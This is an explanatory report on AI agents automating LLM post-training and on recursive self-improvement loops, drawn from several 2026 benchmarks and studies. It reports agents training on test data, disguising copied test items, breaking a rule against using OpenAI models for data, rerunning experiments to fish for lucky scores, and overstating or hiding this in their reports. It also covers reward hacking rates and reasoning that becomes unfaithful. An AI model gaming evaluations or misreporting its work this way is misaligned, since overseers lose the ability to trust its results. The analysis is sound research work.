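After ten hours of work, the best agent had trained a model that scored only five points higher than the original model with a better prompt. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by correcting the format of the answers with simple fine-tuning. Reaching 50% would probably take reinforcement learning, distillation or new methods.

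The gains varied widely by benchmark. Opus 4.6 raised the average score from 1.5% to 75.9% on BFCL, where format matters most, but only from 1.7% to 5.0% on AIME, where the official models averaged 29.2%.

Agents beat the official models in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version. SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, compared with 84% for the official version, even though its developers had trained it to use tools. Gemma-3-4B also reached 33% on GPQA, compared with 31% for the official version, a difference of about nine questions that could be due to chance.

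### Cheating

As Rank and colleagues tested more agents, the judge found 23 cases of agents training on test material. Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. Most involved HumanEval. In one case, the agent copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

Other agents cheated more openly. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times to make the model memorise them. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official Qwen3-1.7B after several failed attempts at training. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to write training data, but did so more than four hours later, when its own attempts were failing. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the agent's context window.

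Some violations may have been mistakes. The public copy of BFCL labels its test questions "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on them with three of the four base models. The same agent scored the 89% on BFCL, so that result deserves some caution, although any run the judge catches loses its score.

Opus 4.6 also entered a grey area when it looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. A human engineer might study failures in much the same way, but if the examples are too close to the test, the score rises without the model learning much that it can use elsewhere. If such a model did the next round of research in a post-training loop, it would be a worse researcher than its score suggested.

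### Have agents caught up with the official models?

Scores rose quickly after March. The best agent scored 27.9% in the version of the paper that Rank and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine learning conference. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper about a more structured agent system, lists later public results, including 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus score is below the 37.2% reported for that model in June. The TrainExplorer system scored 39.0%, which closes 72% of the gap to the official models.

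Agents can do this well without the most expensive models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents had written guides to post-training and pre-downloaded datasets, but used a weaker GPU than the official test.

Gao and colleagues also used PostTrainBench-Lite, a shorter test that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6. It has three base models, four tests and a limit of five hours. The score for each job is

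(agent's score − base score) / (official score − base score)

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 0.63 on this test. Its score on the full benchmark implies that it closed about 66% of the gap there, so the two results agree well.

The most recent figures use version 1.2 of the benchmark, which leaves out BFCL and so removes the test on which agents had gained most. *RSI-Prime* gives results for one base model, Qwen3-4B, including leaderboard scores from early November. The best agent was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

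| Test | Base model | Trained by Fable 5.1 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 25.3 | 53.3 |
| GPQA | 13.4 | 37.5 | 44.6 |
| GSM8K | 41.9 | 91.0 | 93.8 |
| HumanEval | 36.6 | 81.1 | 77.4 |
| Health advice | 13.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| Creative writing | 3.4 | 93.7 | 86.8 |
| Overall | 15.5 | 53.7 | 61.2 |

Agents have not surpassed the official version of Qwen3-4B overall, although Fable 5.1 beat it on three of the six tests. AIME accounts for 6.9 points of Fable 5.1's 7.5-point shortfall. GPT-6 Astra came second among the agents, with a score of 50.8.

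The official versions of the other three base models are weaker, so agents may already have passed them. Applying the new weights to the official models' earlier scores gives about 61 for Qwen3-4B and an average of about 44 for the other three. The average for all four would be about 48. *RSI-Prime* has no results for the other three, so it doesn't show whether an agent has beaten that average.

The software around the agent also matters a lot. Claude Opus 5 scored 39.9 with Claude Code, Anthropic's standard tool for agents, and 50.2 with another system called Locus. Most of the difference came from writing and programming. With Claude Code, its programming score was exactly the base model's, which is the score the benchmark's original rules give to a run in which the agent cheated.

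### What the official models can and can't tell us

Beating an official model on one test is much easier than replacing it, because an official model has to handle whatever its users ask, while an agent in PostTrainBench can produce one model for creative writing and another for mathematics. The model that scored 93.7 on writing may be useless at AIME.

*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) brings the task closer to real post-training by having each agent submit a single model, scored on its average across six tests. As in the *Athanor* campaign, the agent can't ignore the damage that training for one skill does to another.

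The official models also had advantages that the agents lacked. Rank and colleagues note that official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours. Alibaba's use of distillation may also help explain the official Qwen3-4B's lead on AIME. But agents can download public datasets generated by stronger models, so their scores also reflect some help from those models.

For these reasons, the official score isn't the limit of what the base model can reach. An agent could beat it and still leave much room for improvement, or fall short because it had too little time. The benchmark measures how well agents can do a known kind of job, but it provides little evidence of how far a loop could improve a base model without outside data.

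### Agents rarely change their plans

To use a known method well, an agent also has to notice when it has chosen the wrong one. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang et al., 2026) examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs for changes of strategy. It counted switches to a different training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages, but not adjustments to the learning rate or reformatting of the data.

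The agents rarely changed strategy between one training run and the next, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%). Even on AIME, where scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy more than 10.6% of the time. The strategy they tried first depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all of the model's weights, while Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, usually began with a method that trains far fewer.

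Staying with one strategy can be sensible, because the agents managed about four training runs on average and a new strategy takes time to set up. To find out whether the agents were missing a better strategy, Lim and colleagues ran their own experiments, in which Claude Opus 4.6 trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME.

They first gave the agent a journal of its experiments, a library of practical advice about training, and a second agent that could diagnose problems in each checkpoint. With this help, the agent closed 75% of the gap to the official model, up from 49% without it, mostly because it ran more experiments and fixed problems faster. It accepted all 22 suggestions that fitted its current strategy and none of the 21 that would have changed it. For HumanEval, it wrote a program for reinforcement learning but never ran it.

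More thinking didn't solve the problem either. On AIME, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could be chance.

For each test, Lim and colleagues then restarted one finished run from partway through and told the agent to switch to a specific alternative strategy. The new run beat the original all three times, by up to 17.4 percentage points on GSM8K. When they asked the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time. The experiment is small, and the researchers chose both the alternative and when to switch, but it shows that the agent could carry out a better plan than the one it chose.

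The results may not apply to the newest agents. Lim and colleagues used Opus 4.6 because in early trials Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave very different results from run to run or trained on test data.

*TrainExplorer* suggests that a better procedure can overcome much of this reluctance. Its planning agent reads a library of more than 300 papers and lists strategies that suit the task. Three other agents then take turns proposing an experiment, running it and explaining the result. Each experiment changes only one part of the training process, so the agents can tell what caused any improvement.

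*TrainExplorer* compares its system with Claude Code, using GLM-5.2 as the language model in both. TrainExplorer changed strategy in 37.5% of steps and scored 39.0%, while Claude Code changed strategy in 9.5% of steps and scored 31.7%. On the smallest base model, TrainExplorer's score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the planning stage, and to 34.2% when a single experiment could change several things at once.

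Other kinds of structure can help even more. GLM-4.7 scored 7.5% in the March results, no better than the base models without post-training. It scored 33.4% with ANDES, a system that gives the agent both a tool for generating training data and reports on what the data lacks.

People designed these systems, but a loop could keep using them without further human help. Agents would then need less judgement of their own to apply known methods. However, the planning library contains only published methods, so it can't supply the new ones a loop would need later.

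### Can agents invent a better training method?

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can match a discovery that human researchers made but the agents have never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, from October. The discovery was SDPO, the method above in which a model learns from feedback on its own mistakes.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. That is enough for about 80 complete reinforcement learning runs on a model with four billion parameters, based on the compute figure given earlier. The agents had no internet access.

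Neither agent found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by reusing ideas from earlier work. It also made training much slower, so when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar running times, it achieved only 15% of SDPO's improvement. Fable 5's method achieved none.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 said its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also described methods as new when they were largely borrowed or had little effect.

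Suppose a method has no effect, and its score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the true average. If a loop accepted this as an improvement, the next round would build on a method that did nothing. A person, or a separate program that repeats the experiment, can catch the error, but this takes time and compute.

The agents had trouble implementing SDPO as well as coming up with the idea. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and appeared to remember its details. Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

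InnovationEval sets a high bar because Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human research projects don't produce anything as good. The agents' failure therefore doesn't show that they are worse than a typical researcher with the same budget. InnovationEval also covers only one discovery, and Epoch AI plans to test others.

### Improving ten existing algorithms

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tests a wider range of problems. In each of its ten tasks, the agent receives a working research program and must improve the training algorithm. The tasks include supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for language models, as well as image generation and removing weights from a trained network.

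The agent has four hours on one B300 GPU to change the program, using a quick test to check its ideas. The researchers then discard everything except the code, run it from the beginning for up to 12 hours, and score the result with an evaluator the agent has never had access to. The agent therefore has to choose a change based on short experiments, without seeing the result of the full run.

A score of 0.1 means that the new program does as well as the original. Above that,

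score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (new result − original result) / (best possible result − original result)

For example, one agent improved a program that trains a model to follow instructions, raising the model's result from 42.4% to 62.2%. The best possible result is 100%, so the agent scored about 0.41.

Chi and colleagues tested 29 combinations of model and reasoning effort, covering six models. The average score was 0.166, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 0.250. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent left the program worse than before or produced nothing usable.

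These averages partly reflect a harsh scale. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is very unlikely to reach 100% on hard programming problems, however good its training. The results for the five tasks closest to language-model post-training are easier to interpret:

| Task | Original result | Best result | Attempts that beat the original (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning for programming | 12.7% | 13.8% | 2 |
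| Distillation for AIME problems | 43.6% | 44.9% | 5 |
| Training a model to judge answers | 74.9 | 77.1 | 8 |
| Preference training for following instructions | 42.4% | 62.2% | 22 |
| Reinforcement learning on a multi-step puzzle | 17.0% | 100% | 17 |

Agents made large improvements on two of these tasks and hardly any on the others. Each combination had only one attempt, so some of the small improvements may be noise.

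The agents that got perfect scores on the puzzle did so by abandoning reinforcement learning. They wrote a program that could find the best move in any position, used it to label many positions, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This was a clever solution, but it works only where an agent can write a program that already solves the problem, and it isn't a better form of reinforcement learning.

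Of the 263 agent submissions whose changes the researchers could classify, 141 adjusted only settings such as the length of training, the learning rate or the choice of checkpoint. The other 122 changed how the model learned, by altering the goal of training, the feedback, the update rule or the data. These 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. Agents built on stronger models made the second kind of change more often, so the changes may not have caused the whole difference.

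As agents' reasoning effort increased from the lowest level to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues think the extra effort helped mainly by getting agents to attempt deeper changes, rather than by making those attempts better.

The agents with the best submissions often started by building a way to measure progress. In a task about averaging the weights of 72 models, one agent cut the time to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38, so it could compare several methods quickly. Few agents worked this way, but an agent that finds such shortcuts can run far more experiments on the same hardware, which would ease the compute limit discussed earlier.

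### Would the results hold for a leading model?

Post-training a leading model is a much larger job than any of these tests. One PostTrainBench run uses ten GPU-hours, a ten-thousandth of the amount used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. An agent working on a small model can see the result of a mistake within hours and try again. Even so, Gao and colleagues found that frontier agents sometimes trained a model several times without noticing that a wrong setting kept it from ending its answers. The same mistake in a large run could waste days of computing on thousands of chips.

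An agent at that scale would also have to judge methods from small experiments, which carries the risks described earlier. PostTrainBench doesn't test this, because the agent trains the same small model it submits. AI4AI-Bench tests a modest version, giving agents four hours of experiments before a run of up to 12 hours. The agents often chose changes that made the result worse.

An agent post-training a leading model also could not download data written by a stronger model, because no such data would exist. PostTrainBench scores therefore probably overstate how well the same agents could improve a leading model.

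The short time limit may have the opposite effect. Reinforcement learning is slow, so it makes sense for an agent with ten hours to rely on supervised fine-tuning, as nearly all of them did in March. But those agents didn't make good use of extra time. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and agents with a 20-hour limit often quit before the tenth hour. TrainExplorer used its time better, raising its best AIME score from 13.3% to 33.3% during the second half of its ten hours.

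The size of the models explains less well why agents failed to invent a better method. SDPO works on a model with eight billion parameters, so people had found an important improvement at that scale.

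## Does a post-trained model become better at improving models?

In the tests described so far, the model that came out of post-training never did any research. A post-training loop speeds up only if that model does the next round of research better than its predecessor would have.

### How to test for compounding

The simplest test is to compare the old and new models on the same research job. Suppose M₀ does the first round of research and produces M₁. Both models then get the same base model to improve, the same task and the same budget. If M₁ achieves a larger gain, or the same gain sooner, the first round produced a better researcher. A good second round by M₁ alone proves little, because M₀ might have done just as well.

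A better researcher may not speed up the loop, because the next gain may be harder to find. Suppose the first gain took M₀ 100 GPU-hours, and M₁ needs half as many GPU-hours as M₀ for the same job. If the second gain would have taken M₀ 150 GPU-hours, M₁ finds it in 75, and the loop speeds up. If it would have taken M₀ 300, M₁ needs 150, and the loop slows down even though M₁ is still twice as efficient as M₀. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the improvement in the researcher (recursive gain) from the difficulty of the next gain (frontier hardness), and adds a third quantity, the delay before a more capable model makes research more productive.

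*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a small example that meets the stricter standard. A search program organises its data as it works. Each round makes two more words findable and takes less work than the round before. Undoing the first division of the data made in one round makes the next round take just as much work as that round did, so the reduction must come from the earlier improvement. Nobody has shown this as clearly with language models.

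### Models trained to do post-training

Two projects from November 2026 come close to the swap test. In the first, Gao and colleagues turned research papers and existing tests into RSI-Dojo, a set of 281 tasks in which an agent has to improve a small model. Frontier models worked on the tasks, and the team kept 324 sessions in which the agent avoided common mistakes and measurably improved the small model. The team then fine-tuned two Qwen models on these sessions and compared the fine-tuned models with the originals on PostTrainBench.

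*RSI-Prime* did something similar with a larger model, GLM-5.3, and 350 records of training experiments. It kept a record only if the experiment closed more than half the gap between the base model and the official one. GLM-5.3 then reviewed the individual decisions in the records and flagged 7.6% as problematic. The fine-tuning did not train the model to write the messages linked to flagged decisions, but left them in the context so that the model could still learn from what happened next.

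Subtracting the untrained base models' score from each agent's score gives the gain that each researcher achieved:

| Researcher | Gain before training (points) | Gain after training (points) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.2 | 8.9 | Gao and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5.6 | 22.4 | Gao and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.1 | 32.8 | *RSI-Prime* |

Post-training can therefore make a model much better at post-training other models. The GLM-5.3 result is unlikely to be noise, because even combining the original model's best run on each of the six tests would give an overall score of only about 40, compared with 48 after training. The original's scores did vary a lot, from 26 to 53 on the writing test alone. The training records contained material related to HumanEval, one of the six tests, but that test contributed only half a point of the improvement.

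The Qwen models learned from other models' work, so part of their progress was catching up. After training, the larger one matched GLM-5.2 and so outperformed the models that had produced its training records. It may have outperformed them because it learned only from their better sessions. On the shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 53 after training on sessions that passed both filters, but 31 or 26 when the team applied only one filter.

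The filters also removed most sessions on hard mathematics, because few produced a measurable gain. The trained model still made no progress on AIME problems in that shorter benchmark. Like RLVR, learning to do research from successful experiments is therefore difficult where success is rare.

Neither project ran a second round, so neither could show compounding. The researchers improved small models that did no research. Gao and colleagues state that they did not use their trained models to produce an improved successor.

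### Two cycles of self-training

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, did hand the work over. Their method, MASS, uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, in every role. A cycle has two stages:

1. The model writes a plan for a team of copies of itself, specifying who does what, in what order, and what each copy reports back. The team carries out a research task, the model compares the result with its best so far, and then it revises the plan.
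2. The team carries out the best plan 18 times on each of eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. The model ranks the results, and the researchers fine-tune it on the top 15 for each task, with the plan removed from the initial instructions.

The fine-tuned model then takes over all the roles for the next cycle. After two cycles, its results on six public benchmarks, and its agreement with two stronger models as a judge, were:

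| | Original | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programming) | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench (machine learning research, out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (research projects) | 5.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| DSBench (data science, scaled score) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
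| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Agreement with outside judges | 73% | 91% | 93% |

On the first four benchmarks, the score per output token rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6, partly because the outputs were shorter. On DSBench, for example, the score itself rose by only 2%.

On MLR-Bench, the model mainly improved at finishing papers. It delivered 31 of 60 originally, 36 after one cycle and 50 after two, while the average score of delivered papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88. AstaBench shows the same pattern. The extra papers may have been on harder topics, which could explain the lower average, but there is no sign that quality rose. Scores on the two software tests fell slightly after each cycle. These declines are about as large as the normal variation between runs, but they could matter to a self-improvement loop because post-training research is largely programming.

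It is unclear whether the gains compounded. On three research tasks kept out of training, outside judges preferred the first new model to the original 53.9% of the time, and the second new model to the first 60.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues describe this as a larger second gain, but the first figure comes from only 30 pairs of outputs, each judged six times. Its standard error could be as high as nine points, more than the difference between the two figures. The model's judging improved by 18 points in the first cycle and 2 in the second. Lee and colleagues did not run a third cycle.

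They ran a version of the swap test after the first cycle. The original model carried out plans from both versions, and judges preferred the results of the newer version's plans 64% of the time. The new model, or at least the process built on it, had become better at planning. However, the comparison included the tasks the model had trained on, and planning a team's work is only a small part of post-training research.

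Another control suggests that much of the first cycle's gain was sharpening. Across 11 tasks, judges preferred the new model to the original 62.4% of the time when neither had instructions about teamwork, but 53.5% of the time when both were told to organise a team. The original could already coordinate a team, but without being told to, it delegated work in only 1 of 110 runs, compared with 48 after the first cycle and 87 after the second. A third cycle would therefore have had much less to gain from teaching the model to delegate.

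### Letting the improved agent take over

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent more freedom by letting Qwen3.8-27B change both its own weights and its harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. Each run allowed ten three-hour rounds. Any new version the agent submitted became the agent for the next round if it worked, whether or not it was more capable.

In one run, the researchers asked the agent to make better use of knowledge, without naming a test. A change to the harness raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 82% to 85%. The updated agent then fine-tuned its own model on 48 training examples it had written, which raised accuracy to 88%. This second gain, the only one from post-training, was no larger than the first, and each was only about 15 questions out of 500. The researchers did not test what the original agent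 would have achieved in the second round. The run had time for ten rounds but produced no third version.

Progress in the same run was uneven. The agent's AIME score rose from 53% to 67%, but its GPQA score fell from 65% to 53%, and its success rate on Terminal-Bench fell by more than half.

The team also had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra improve the same agent from outside. These stronger models didn't consistently improve the agent more than it improved itself. Sol used about 1.2 hours of the available time and Astra used 4 to 7, while the agent used 25 to 29. In the runs without benchmark feedback, neither Sol nor Astra changed the model's weights. So a more capable model isn't necessarily a better researcher, at least under these instructions. A post-training loop could raise its model's general scores without making the next round's improvement any larger.

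The cleanest swap test so far did not change the model's weights. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. In an eight-day run, seven of 99 proposed rewrites improved the agent, raising its score from 0.703 to 0.778. A human-designed agent proposed all of the rewrites, so the gains in this run couldn't compound.

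The researchers then let the fifth improved agent do the proposing and compared it with the human-designed one over three 50-step runs each, all from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The improved agent got near its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-designed one, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

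More runs would have been too expensive. If two researchers differ by half of the typical variation between runs, a standard statistical test needs about 63 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A loop that promotes only better researchers would need a similar number of runs every round. If it skips the comparison, it may promote a worse researcher.

The September 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* found the same gap in earlier work. Systems can keep useful changes, and in limited settings they can improve how they make later changes, but no study has shown that their improvement reliably accelerates.

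### What do laboratories measure?

AI companies can observe much larger loops. Campbell reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research, a figure for August 2026. Anthropic put the share at under 1% for February. AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research in August, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). In its risk report from the same month, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

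These figures show that AI does a rapidly growing share of the work, but like METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall pace, they don't isolate the effect of post-training. New base models, better tools or staff who delegate more could also raise Claude's share.

Even if AI did 100% of the work, each round of improvement could still yield smaller gains than the last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, likewise warns that growing AI participation doesn't by itself show that improvement sustains itself.

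A lab could isolate the effect of post-training by giving the same research tasks to two checkpoints that share a base model but differ in post-training. If SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and GPT-5 share a base model, OpenAI already has suitable models.

### What happens when the feedback is wrong?

An error in scoring does more damage in a loop than in a single training run, because the next researcher learns from it. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. How many of the accepted answers are correct depends on how often the model succeeds:

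| Model's true success rate | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

Even if a verifier works well on easy problems, most of the answers it accepts on hard ones can be wrong. This limits how much a model can improve by searching for rare successes and training on them. Formal proof checkers and thorough software tests make far fewer errors, so repeating this process can improve a model further on tasks where they apply.

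The table assumes that the model makes honest mistakes. A model that learns to exploit the verifier will make the wrong answers more common, as the agents that trained on test questions did. Srikanth and colleagues measured this kind of reward hacking on a task outside AIDE²'s selection tests. Agents wrote small programs for graphics chips and timed each one in isolation. The researchers then checked whether the speed-up held in a real training run. The original agent reward hacked in 55% of 38 cases, the final one in 32%, and the human-designed one in 39%.

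So reward hacking doesn't have to grow as agents improve. AIDE² judged each new agent by results on data the agent couldn't see, which probably helped. One rewrite repaired a faulty scoring program when it could have exploited the fault. But a 32% rate of reward hacking would still be a serious problem for a loop that accepted the visible scores.

### Can a model grade itself?

Where no program can check the work, the model may have to judge its own results, and it may miss the mistakes it tends to make. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the model's judgments agreed more with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 after two cycles, even though it wasn't trained to judge. This is encouraging, but those models can also be wrong, and two cycles are too few to show whether small errors build up.

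Thinking of better plans was also a bigger bottleneck than judging in that experiment. Replacing the judge with GPT-5.5 helped less than replacing both the judge and the planner.

Qu and colleagues found clearer signs of declining performance. Without benchmark feedback, their agent had to write its own tests. It was told to avoid losing existing abilities, but all four runs ended with a lower score on at least one of the four benchmarks. Benchmark feedback didn't fully solve the problem. When the agent could measure its SimpleQA score during the run, the score still fell from 82% to 65.6%.

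Even a correct answer can leave a misleading record of how the model reached it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether models use the reasoning they write. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured how likely the model already was to give its final answer. Their score is

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

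where T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, pₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and JS measures how far that probability is from its value at the end. If the model has settled on its answer before it starts writing, every term is near zero and so is the score.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy improved overall, but this score fell on 19 of them. The team also asked another model to work out the answer from the written reasoning, with and without the question. On 17 kinds of puzzle, training made the two answers less likely to match, a sign that the reasoning had become vaguer. Where both scores ended low, the written reasoning contributed little, since training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

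This makes it harder to check research that has no automatic verifier, because reading the researcher's reasoning is one of the few ways to check it. It also makes records of that reasoning worse training material for the next round. Yu and colleagues largely avoided the problem, at least in small models, by first fine-tuning on a few good examples of reasoning, or by adding the two scores to the reward, which preserved accuracy.

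### Scoring research taste

Some of the most important research decisions, such as which experiment to run next, are also the hardest to score. Choosing an experiment draws on what researchers call taste. To find out whether the choice was good, someone has to run the experiment and, ideally, the alternatives. Some good ideas also look bad until someone has worked on them for weeks.

Anthropic tested Claude's research taste at difficult points in real research sessions by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is fast progress, but if the test rewards agreement, a perfect score would show only that Claude chooses as people do. A self-improvement loop that has to outperform human researchers would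 need another measure.

*RSI-Prime* judged each decision by what the agent knew at the time, regardless of how the experiment turned out. The judge checked whether the agent had read the evidence correctly, made a sensible choice and carried it out properly. Human reviewers accepted 97.5% of a sample of these judgments. Training on the approved decisions worked better than training on all decisions.

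However, it may be much better at removing mistakes than at recognising unusually good ideas. About 92% of the decisions counted as high quality, so the label doesn't separate competent choices from brilliant ones. Sensible decisions may be enough to apply known methods well, but the agents in InnovationEval failed to find a new one.

### Does the loop need practice in the real world?

Tom Reed, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence across all fields. Reed thinks getting good at a task takes practice at that task, and that the feedback has to come from using AI in the real world, which is slow and expensive. Automated AI researchers confined to a data centre would raise their models' benchmark scores and seem to be approaching superintelligence, but the gains would not carry over to work outside. Reed calls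 this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

One reply is that the models only need to be good at AI research to keep the loop going, and they can get plenty of practice at that in a data centre. Each training run is an experiment with a real result, and 350 recorded experiments were enough to make GLM-5.3 a much better post-trainer. If so, a lack of practice in medicine or law might leave the models weak in those fields for some time without slowing the research.

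Some evidence suggests that research skill transfers beyond the tests used to develop it. The final agent from AIDE² matched or beat the human-designed agent on four outside benchmarks. One of these, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike any of the selection tasks. This is evidence against the strongest version of Reed's argument, that gains from an isolated loop would be mostly an illusion.

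But a loop still needs good measures, because it has to evaluate its researchers by how well the models they produce score on some set of tests. If the tests miss an ability that research depends on, the models can lose that ability while their scores rise, much as Qu and colleagues' agent got worse at science questions while improving on factual ones. The risk is smaller for abilities that quickly affect the next experiment, such as programming, than for judgment about long projects.

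AI researchers might also weaken Reed's limit by finding ways for models to learn from much less practice, though a post-training loop could use only the methods that work on its existing base model.
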